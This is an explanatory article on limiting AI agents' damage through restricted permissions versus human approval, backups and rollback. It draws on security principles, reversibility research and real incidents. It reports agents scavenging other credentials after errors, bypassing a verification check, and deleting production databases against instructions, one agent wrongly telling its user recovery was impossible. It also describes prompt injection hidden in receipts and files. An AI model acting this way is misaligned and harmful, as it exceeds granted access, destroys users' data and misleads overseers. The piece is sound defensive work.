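# Restricting What AI Agents Can Do, or Relying on Human Override and Recovery

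## What the choice is and where its principles come from

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. Agents edit code, query databases, send email and buy things. Anyone who deploys one has two broad ways to limit the damage it does. The first is to restrict the agent by giving it less access, confining it, and having it enter a safe state when something breaks. The second is to leave the agent its full abilities and rely on people to approve, interrupt and repair what it does. Both approaches are older than AI. Restriction comes from computer security and safety engineering, and reliance on quick repair has a history in running large internet services.

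Suppose a company connects a coding agent to its code repository and customer database, and a developer asks it to fix a billing bug. The agent finds malformed records in the database and writes a script to correct them, but an error in the script would make it overwrite good invoices along with bad ones. If the agent has read-only access to the database, the script fails and the invoices survive, but the developer has to correct the records herself, and she may run the same faulty script. If the agent has write access, the company can still have it show her each command before running it, and can keep a backup of the table. The good invoices are then safe only if she catches the error, or if somebody notices the damage and the backup is recent.

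In *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe the same choice. They split the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, they write, but the blast radius keeps growing as agents gain capability and access. A year earlier, they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access was routine by the time they wrote. A company can cap the blast radius by supervising the agent's behaviour or by limiting what the agent can reach. In practice, repair goes with supervision, because a backup helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

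### How an agent acts and why it does harm

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. The user writes a request, and the model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the user's email. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call, and the loop continues until the task is done. If a tool uses a database, only the surrounding software connects to it, using a credential, which is a password, token or key that the database accepts as proof of authority. The database checks the credential but has no information about the reason for the request.

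An agent's tools and credentials together determine its action set, which is everything it can do in its environment, however unlikely. Training and instructions change how likely the agent is to take each action, but they don't change the set.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a permission system for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might use its access badly. The agent may be overeager, working towards the user's goal but going further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. The agent may also make an honest mistake about how much its actions will affect, treating a shared resource as a test copy, or someone else's branch (a separate line of work in the repository) as its own. In a prompt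 injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Lastly, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though they evaluate every model for it before release.

The same log includes cases in which agents deleted remote branches, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness. The log is good evidence that such incidents happen without any attacker, but it can't show how often, because it comes from one company and the engineers give no totals.

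The four causes look different to a supervisor. Overeager actions resemble reasonable problem-solving, with no hostile reasoning to catch. After an honest mistake, the agent's explanation is sincere but wrong, and a reviewer who relies on it will repeat the mistake. A misaligned model might pick actions that look harmless. The cause hardly matters for containment. Anthropic's engineers point out that a credential that never enters the agent's enclosure cannot leak from it, whether the trouble started with the model, an attacker or the user. They also count careless and malicious users as a risk, though such users are not among the four causes. This is a strong argument for restriction, but somebody must draw the limit in the right place, usually before the work starts.

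### Principles from computer security

The principles for setting such limits date from a time when many people shared one computer. Multics was a time-sharing system at MIT whose designers had to control which users' programs could reach which files. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) listed five design principles from the project. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) extended the list to eight, four of which are directly relevant to agents.

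Least privilege means giving a program or user only the access its task needs. Saltzer argued that this limits the harm an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Because he had both accidents and attacks in mind, the principle applies to overeager agents as well as hijacked ones.

Default deny means refusing every action that nobody has expressly permitted. Saltzer argued that this makes design mistakes easier to notice. The designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects. Under default deny, such an oversight leads to a refusal, which people notice quickly. If the system instead allows everything that isn't forbidden, the oversight leaves something open, and normal use may never reveal it. For example, a company that forgets to permit its coding agent to run tests will find out when the agent first tries,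 but if it forgets to forbid a destructive database command, it may not find out until the agent uses it.

This principle produces false denials, which block harmless and wanted actions, and the Multics designers did not always follow it. They let a file's owner exclude one named member of a project because listing all the other members was clumsy. Saltzer's argument also relies on someone noticing a refusal, but an agent that is refused may look for another way to proceed. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification.

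Complete mediation means checking every access to every object against current authority, and distrusting any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Smith (2012), reviewing which of the eight principles had lasted, called this one sensible but obsolete, because on a modern network the firewall, the spam filter and the antivirus program each inspect only part of the traffic, and none is sufficient alone. Christodorescu and colleagues find a related gap in agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, where a rule about clicks does little to restrict what the agent does. It is better to check the web request that a click sends, because the request shows what the click does.

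Another principle is psychological acceptability, which means protection must be easy enough that people apply it routinely and correctly. Saltzer warned that if one administrator must set all the permissions, that person becomes a bottleneck and users adopt habits that bypass the system. This problem affects both restriction and supervision. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users set up blanket permissions for convenience, and users who must approve every command stop paying close attention to what they approve.

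Saltzer and Schroeder also considered reliably recording break-ins instead of preventing them. They doubted this would work on computers, because an intruder who can change data may also be able to change the record. Smith notes that logging has nevertheless become essential. Supervising an agent and repairing its mistakes depends on such a record, so it should be stored where the agent cannot write to it.

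None of these principles determines which permissions a particular agent should have. A phone app has a developer, a fixed purpose and code that someone can analyse to work out which permissions it needs. An agent's policy has to be worked out from a sentence written by its user. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a certain GitLab issue "that we're done". The right policy allows the agent to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing more. The user's next request needs a different policy, and by then the agent has read text that an attacker may have written. The researchers treat how to update permissions safely under these conditions as an open research problem.

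### The order of measures in safety engineering

Safety engineers have worked on a related problem, how to prevent machines and materials from hurting people unintentionally. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four categories. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the categories to machine learning, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, developed the comparison. Each category also has a counterpart for the billing agent.

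| Category | In engineering | In machine learning (Varshney and Alemzadeh) | For the billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret, built on causes of the outcome | No login to the production database |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that bears twice its maximum load | A bound on risk under the worst mismatch between training and test data | A cap on rows changed per hour, well below what the company could repair |
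| Safe fail | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | A "reject option": the model declines to predict and a person decides | A database transaction that undoes itself if the script stops halfway |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Open data, careful design of what the user sees | A rule that a second developer reviews every migration |

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes engineers' preference for excluding a hazard over enclosing it. For example, using fireproof material is better than keeping flammable material at a low temperature. By that standard, never giving an agent a credential is better than relying on a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.

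Machinery standards turn the preference into a fixed order. ISO 12100 is the general international standard for safe machine design, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces its 2010 text. ISO is revising that text, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft from July 2026. Designers must first remove hazards or reduce risks through the design of the machine itself. Where that is not practicable or not enough, they add guards and protective devices. They may use warnings and instructions only for the risk that still remains. The stated reason is that experience shows built-in properties tend to stay effective, while even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. Supervision and permit-to-work systems appear separately, as measures for the machine's user. A developer who approves an agent's commands one at a time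 is doing this kind of supervision. The standard rates measures the designer builds in as preferable to the user's measures and usually more effective.

The ranking only partly applies to AI agents. ISO 12100 covers injury and damage to health but not damage to property. A serious injury can be permanent, whereas a database table can often be restored from a backup, so the case for putting prevention first is weaker for much of what an agent does. A machine's designer also starts by defining its intended use and foreseeable misuse, but an agent gets its task later, from the user's request. Designing out every hazard can also remove the ability the company wanted the agent for. The standard partly allows for this by ranking the machine's ability to perform its function directly after safety.

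Hansson also gives a reason to keep the later defences when the early ones look sufficient. People believed that the Titanic's watertight compartments made it unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a new ship with a convincing analysis that it cannot sink. By that analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. The equivalent for an AI agent is keeping backups even when it runs in a sandbox.

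Some designers start with recovery. In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, a 2002 outline of joint work at Stanford and Berkeley, Fox treated faults, bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with and focused on fast repair. His examples were services such as email and web portals, where an outage means lost time and money. An AI agent can also do harm that a restart can't undo, such as leaking a key.

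### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Security and safety engineers use "fail-safe" to mean different things. Saltzer called a default of no access "more fail-safe", and he and Schroeder named the principle "fail-safe defaults". Their principle applies to requests that no rule covers. Safety engineers use the term for breakdowns. A fail-safe boiler valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high. Smith observes that security writers now often say "deny by default", and that the older phrase applies to safety and control systems too. He gives the example of a shop's back door, which stays locked against thieves and has a panic lock that lets people out in an emergency.

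NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute, has one principle that a failure should not set off further failures and another that recovery should not lead to unacceptable loss. Refusing access does not guarantee either. Suppose the coding agent is halfway through a migration when its permission to write expires. Default deny blocks the next write, as intended, but this leaves the customer records in two formats, only one of which the billing program can read. Restoring the old structure or completing the new one would each give a safe state, the condition that designers choose for a system to enter when something fails, but both require more writes. A company therefore has to decide separately what to refuse by default and what state the system should end up in after a failure.

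### Which measure for which action

Working systems combine the approaches, often within a single product. In the permission system Anthropic describes, Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, because those tools cannot change anything. It also edits files inside the project without asking, because the developer can review the edits afterwards using version control (software that records each change to the code). Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to a second model, which can block them before they run. Anthropic's engineers say this model does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

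The company with the billing bug could similarly use different measures for different actions. It might let the agent edit any code, have it run the script on a copy of the database, require the developer's approval before the script touches the live table, and give the agent no access to the system that emails invoices. Each measure suits its action but would be a poor choice for some of the others. Approving every file edit would exhaust the developer, and restoring a backup can't recall an invoice that a customer has already read. The company has to decide which measure to mainly rely on for each action, and that depends first on whether anyone can undo the action.

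## Finding out which actions can be undone, and how

The company with the billing bug can rely on recovery only for damage that it is able to repair. Suppose the agent's faulty script has run on the live table and overwritten several hundred good invoices. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for putting everything back exactly as it was:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
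- Whoever has to undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup from the previous night lacks the invoices that clerks have entered since. If only the database host can load the backup, the developer has to wait for the host's support staff. Loading it also can't retract wrong invoices that customers have already received. A complete log of changes may not be enough to undo them, because it records the earlier state but doesn't give anyone the power to restore it.

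### Rollback and compensation

Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect nobody can exactly reverse. If the agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund one charge, but the customer will have been without the money for some days and may have missed another payment because of it. The company has to know beforehand what harm such a mistake could cause, and decide which effects it would accept being unable to undo. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete command doesn't settle either question.

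A database groups changes into a transaction and can discard all of them until a program commits the transaction. After the commit, other users can see the new values and build on them, and anyone who wants the old values back has to make a new change that reverses the first. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a small database program. The tool committed each update before it returned, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel. They restored the row with a second update that wrote back values they had saved.

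Some writers also use "rollback" to mean compensation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, wants a supervising system to be able to "roll back a committed effect". Even in a database, undoing a committed effect requires compensation. A company buying an agent product that promises rollback should ask whether the promise covers effects outside the product.

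### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them, and suggest how freely an agent may act in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act alone | Reading the invoice table |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Editing a private file with a saved copy |
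| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Charging a card, if a refund would settle the matter |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Removing a colleague's access to the repository |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls or makes up for the effect | Never act alone | Emailing invoices to customers |

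Each tool gets the class of its broadest effect, and written rules lower the class for specific inputs. These rules have to be narrow because commands that look harmless can change things. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, may call a function that writes data. A tool that no rule or record covers counts as irreversible, which applies default deny to recovery.

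The two researchers applied the classes to 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They labelled 333 of the tools (62.1%) as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 (21.5%) as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that have an effect, more than half are irreversible and only about 15% are restorable. These figures count each tool once, however often agents call it, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

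The labels are also drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. He rated 148 and agreed with the draft on 75. He placed 67 tools in a less recoverable class and six in a more recoverable one. Disagreement was greatest in the class that matters most for recovery, where he kept only one of the 31 tools the draft had labeled restorable. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it. Under the draft rules, a notification sent as a side effect doesn't make an action irreversible, but a reviewer who counts every notification will disagree. With only one reviewer, who is also a co-author, nobody can say whose labels are right. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to assume that anyone can tell from a tool's description whether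 its effects are restorable.

Tools in this standard already carry simpler hints, which mark them as read-only or destructive. There is no hint for compensation. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. If a company required approval for everything less recoverable than a restorable action, switching from the hints to the draft labels would change whether 61 tools need approval. Of these, 20 would need it only under the labels and 41 only under the hints.

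To estimate how often such a policy would interrupt people, the researchers applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public test collections. Testers had planted a prompt injection in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 had no attack. The researchers counted the calls at which the agent would have had to stop for a person's approval, and compared this with a simpler rule of stopping before every call that writes. In the runs without an attack, the reversibility policy did not reduce the number of stops. The agent would have stopped 1,904 times under that policy and 1,895 times under the simpler rule, or about 1.6 times per run either way.

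The policy did cover more attacks. In 29 attacked runs, the researchers could tie the attacker's success to a particular action. Their policy would have stopped the agent before that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule would have done so in 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on the policy treating a web page fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read data, since a web request can carry data out. When the researchers counted such fetches as ordinary reading, coverage fell to 18.

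Saving copies in advance barely helped in these recordings. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for saving a copy, and just one of those 15 was in a run without an attack, so the copies removed one prompt from the 1,904. The test collections consist largely of airline bookings, retail orders, phone support and office messages. A coding agent would probably gain more because it spends much of its time on files. These results are projections, because a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next.

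### When restoring a copy erases later work

Restoring a snapshot can also erase later work, a problem the three conditions do not cover. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's mistaken edit to a file, followed by a colleague's legitimate edit, and tried three ways of undoing the mistake. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's work every time. A more cautious procedure restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left the mistake in place. The third procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. When the two edits were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

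Git, the most common version control program, had similar problems. Its usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases, but if a colleague had made a commit after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed while merging two branches, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

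The SQLite result is the most worrying for anyone who automates recovery. The agent had mistakenly created a table, and deleting the table undid the mistake but also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a program that checked only for that match would have reported complete success despite the lost row. A proper check has to confirm that the mistake is gone and that later work survives, and there is more later work to protect when a mistake goes unnoticed for longer.

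These were small tests on invented files, with two or four text variants per case and edits made one after another. They don't cover simultaneous edits or measure how often restoring causes such losses. Showing that restoring can cause them doesn't require a large sample, though, because a snapshot contains nothing that happened after it was taken.

The same action can also have different outcomes in different programs. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor. So a company that wants to treat closing a tab as reversible has to test it in the browser its agent uses.

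### The argument for fast repair

The case for recovery doesn't require every action to be reversible. Fox's recovery-oriented computing, joint work with David Patterson, Aaron Brown and others, starts from the standard formula for availability, the share of time in which a service works:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, or how long the service runs on average before it breaks. MTTR is the mean time to repair. Suppose an agent breaks the billing service once every 1,000 hours and each repair takes 10 hours. Availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0%. Making failures half as frequent would raise it to 2,000 / 2,010, or 99.5%. Halving the repair time instead would give 1,000 / 1,005, also 99.5%. Cutting repairs to six minutes would give 99.99%.

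Faster repair is attractive to a company that buys its model from somebody else, because the company can't easily make the model fail a hundred times less often but might be able to restore a database a hundred times faster. Repair time is also easier to measure than failure rate, because a team can stage a failure and time the repair, but has to wait for real failures to learn how often they happen. Repair time does, however, include the time it takes somebody to notice the failure.

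In 2003, Brown and Patterson described an email server with an undo function. The operator rewound the server to a point before the mistake, repaired the cause, and then had the server replay what its users had done since. Replaying keeps legitimate work that restoring a plain snapshot would erase, but the server has to record users' actions in a form it can run again.

The formula counts only hours of service, so a leak of the customer list leaves availability unchanged. A service that restarts from an old backup also counts as repaired, even though recent records are missing. A company therefore needs to determine separately how much recent work it can tolerate losing and which harms could occur without affecting the service.

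Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, applied the idea to AI agents. They argue that people judge results more easily than proposals, partly because code is hard to understand by reading it. A developer may overlook an error in a script but spot it at once in the invoices the script produced. So they propose letting the agent act first, then having a person review the outcome and keep or undo it. They concede that for something like an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

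GoEX is also a working program that carries out an agent's actions. For databases, it offers two kinds of undo. In one, the program holds the transaction open until the user approves the result, so the database guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait. In the other, the change takes effect immediately and the model writes a second command that can reverse it. GoEX tests both commands on a small mock database, which the model also writes. This is a weak check, since a model that has misunderstood the real database may repeat the mistake in both commands and the test.

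For web services, GoEX keeps a list of actions and the calls that reverse them. If an action isn't on the list, the model proposes a reversal, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee and aim for the model to be wrong at most once per action, though one mistake is enough to lose a database. Their stricter setting avoids this risk by allowing only actions that developers have already paired with a working reversal.

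One of Patil and colleagues' examples of undo is deleting a message that the agent sent in Slack, a workplace chat program. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, this fails if the message went to outsiders, who may have read it before it was deleted. Patil and colleagues recognise that some actions can't be undone, and for those they propose damage confinement, which means limiting the worst case. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. Their proposal is built around recovery, but it relies on restriction for these actions. The paper describes a design and reports no trial of how often its undo calls succeed.

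### Checkpoints and what they miss

Several research groups built recovery systems for agents in 2026. Most of these systems save checkpoints, which are records of the agent's working environment at a given moment. Many coding agents already use Git for this, but Git restores only files. After a restore, a program that is still running keeps the old file contents in memory and may keep using text that no longer exists on disk.

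Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built *DeltaBox*, a sandbox that restores files and running programs together. They observed that an agent changes little at each step, on average about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. It keeps files in layers. At each checkpoint it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one for new changes, so it can go back by switching to an earlier set of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running programs in memory, which it can quickly duplicate to restore them.

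| System | What it restores | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Files and running programs | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | Files and running programs | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| RippleCP | Project files and the agent's transcript | 4.38 s | 9.69 s |

Dong and colleagues measured DeltaBox, CubeSandbox and E2B on the same coding tasks. They designed DeltaBox to let agents try many approaches and back out of the bad ones. Doing so took up 39% to 51% of the running time on older systems and 1% to 2% on DeltaBox. DeltaBox also saves while the model is producing its next step, so the agent doesn't have to wait. The figures for the fourth system are only roughly comparable because they come from separate tests in *RippleCP* (2026). That system's checkpoints also leave out the folder where Git keeps a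 project's history, so they can't restore the history if an agent damages it.

At these speeds, delay is no longer a good reason to skip checkpoints inside a sandbox. Choosing which one to restore is harder. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound snapshot may contain a document that has already failed a check, or a plan whose assumptions are out of date. But going back too far wastes work. In a synthetic navigation test in *DART* (2026), an agent that started over repeated 12 steps, one that returned to the start of the failed stage repeated four, and one with reviewed checkpoints repeated one. The bookkeeping added about 20 to 50 milliseconds to runs in which nothing went wrong.

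An agent that returns to a checkpoint loses its memory of what happened after that checkpoint, including the mistake it should now avoid. *AgentRewind* (2026) deals with this by restoring the agent and its environment together and giving the agent information from the earlier attempts.

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint does not undo what it has done in the outside world. If the agent issued a refund after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of it and may issue another. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of checkpoint-and-restore systems, concludes that restoring a checkpoint correctly does not make the recovery secure. Waghmare and Sufi describe a remedy from a system called ACRFence, which keeps a record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what a restored agent may retry, so the record has to survive the rollback.

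Recovery remains a small part of research on agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include different kinds of recovery, such as reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think the last kind is the rarest. They call their collection a map of the field and not a census, and much of it concerns agents' memory, so the count can't show how many commercial products let users undo actions. It does suggest that researchers have rarely tested ways to undo outside effects.

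### Four cases of lost data

Four public cases from 2025 and 2026 show how recovery went in real use. They became news because something went badly wrong, and the press rarely reports a restore that goes smoothly, so the cases are weak evidence of how often recovery fails.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service that writes and runs software for its users, deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Vanlightly, an engineer, notes that Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack reported that Masad told users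 Replit had backups and could restore a whole project in one click. The data had survived where the agent couldn't reach it, and the main risk was that Lemkin would believe the agent and not try the rollback. Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's test environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full control over the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent needed one command and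 nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The backups that Crane could see disappeared with the volume, because Railway kept them in the same place. The newest copy he could still use was three months old. He restored it, and his customers spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He published his post before the data was recovered, so it leaves the impression of a permanent loss. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), reports that staff recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and he doesn't say which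 copy the staff used. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane also confirmed the recovery, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that it came two days after the loss.

The deletion was still hard to recover from by Waghmare and Sufi's standard, because nobody at PocketOS had the authority to reverse it. The company depended on Railway's staff, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still did not know whether they could help. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee had told another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that a deletion through the same command was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, rather than through a program, had 48 hours to undo it.

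*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about losing a personal website's database in July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the production database and allowed it to run commands and correct the database's structure. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database structure. The command uses a scratch database, which it empties first, but the agent had given it the address of the production database instead. The command reset all 22 tables, and two vanished because the outdated files it worked from didn't include them. The agent stopped after a few minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

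Backups and data from other sources restored most of the content, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site. Antipov does not say where the backups were. The case is a good argument for judging commands by their inputs, as Waghmare and Sufi's rules do. Someone sorting commands by name might well have let this one run without checking it, because a command for comparing things sounds harmless.

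The fourth case may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a reality series, *The Challenge*, after the finished edit disappeared from a server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources claimed that the production company had let an AI agent into the server and that the agent had deleted everything. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown, and later denied that an agent was responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's own investigation blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4 is the only named party to have given an account, so its denial deserves more weight than the anonymous claim, although the production company, not TV4, ran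 the server.

The recovery is less disputed. The backup had failed, so nobody could restore the edit, but the raw footage survived. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported that TV4 needed a complete new edit and moved the premiere to 2027. Whether a person or an agent deleted the first version, editors can remake the programmes from the footage, but the work will take months.

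### Preparing to recover before the agent starts

In the PocketOS and television cases, the owners found out what their backups could do only when they needed them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure. It lists what a full recovery may need besides the data, including the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools and the steps for converting stored data back to an older format. Before relying on the billing agent's backups, the developer could load last night's copy into a spare database, time the restore, and check that the billing program can read the result.

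The backup also has to be somewhere the agent cannot delete it. A second copy gives little protection if the same token controls both, and the usual remedy is to use narrower tokens. In its current guide, Railway advises customers with production databases to combine three methods. Scheduled snapshots cover routine mistakes. A continuous record of changes lets the owner rebuild the database as it was at a chosen moment, such as just before a bad migration. Owners can also store exported copies with another company and use them to practise restoring.

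A provider can also delay deletion. Railway (2026) changed its programming interface after the PocketOS case, so that a volume stays recoverable for 48 hours after a program deletes it. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting backups too. The delay gives the customer both a recorded state and the authority to restore it, and an honest user who wants the volume gone loses very little. The delay helps only if somebody notices the problem within 48 hours, which is likely for a missing production database but much less likely for a few hundred wrong invoices.

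For smaller changes, the system can save a copy immediately before each action. Waghmare and Sufi's rules let an agent treat an action as restorable because of such a copy only after the system confirms that the copy exists. If saving fails, the action returns to its stricter class. The billing agent's script could store the old value of each invoice before correcting it, and restore that value only if nobody has changed the invoice since. This would have protected the good invoices without erasing the clerks' later work.

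Restoring a saved copy cannot undo a disclosure, and Waghmare and Sufi's rules forbid anyone to reclassify a disclosure as reversible. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises identifying irreversible side effects before switching on a new version of an agent, and controlling them more strictly. For the billing agent, these would include emailing customers, publishing anything and passing on a password. The company has to decide whether the agent needs to be able to do any of these things.

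## Granting the agent only the permissions it needs

An agent that has no way to email customers can't send them a wrong invoice, whether through a mistake or an attack. For effects that nobody can undo, removing the ability is better protection than any recovery plan. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, to "least agency", which also limits how much it may decide on its own. In its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), OWASP also advises against using an agent where the task doesn't need one. A company that only wants to add up last month's receipts can use an ordinary script, which won't follow instructions hidden in a receipt.

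### From broad access to a written policy

Suppose the company with the billing bug also wants an agent to file expense reports. Lena, an employee, asks it to file her expenses for a trip to Lyon from 3 to 6 November. The quickest set-up is to connect the agent to her mailbox, the shared drive and the expense system, with credentials that can do everything Lena can. The agent could then delete her email, or change the bank account that receives her refunds. The company can cut this access down in five steps:

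1. List what the task needs. The agent has to find the receipts in Lena's mailbox, read them, create a report, add a line for each receipt and submit the report to her manager, Omar.
2. Expose only the tools for those steps. The tools for sending email and changing bank details disappear from the list that the model reads.
3. Narrow the inputs. The agent may search only Lena's mailbox and only the dates of the trip, and no single expense may exceed €500.
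4. Issue a credential for this task alone. It can read the mailbox but not change it, it covers only Lena's draft reports, and it expires after an hour. The software around the model holds it, so the agent never sees it.
5. Check every call against the rules in a separate program, which the model can't influence.

The fourth step is easy to skip because the tools already look narrow. But anyone who holds a token can use it without going through the tools, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

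Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that carries out the last step. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its inputs. In a simplified version of their notation, Lena's policy could look like this:

```
allow  search_mail      when mailbox = "lena" and start >= 3 Nov and end <= 6 Nov
allow  read_attachment  when mailbox = "lena"
allow  create_report    when owner = "lena"
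allow  add_line         when amount <= 500 and currency = "EUR"
allow  submit_report    when approver = "omar"
```

Progent applies forbidding rules first, then allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason so the agent can try another approach. The company can also write rules that apply to every task and that no task's policy can override, such as one that forbids all agents to change bank details.

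If one receipt contains hidden instructions to forward Lena's payroll emails to an outside address, the model may obey, but the call fails because no rule allows the agent to send email. But a receipt that turns a €48 dinner into a €480 one breaks no rule. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks, which use only permissions the task needs, so Omar still has to check the report.

### Whether agents choose the lesser tool themselves

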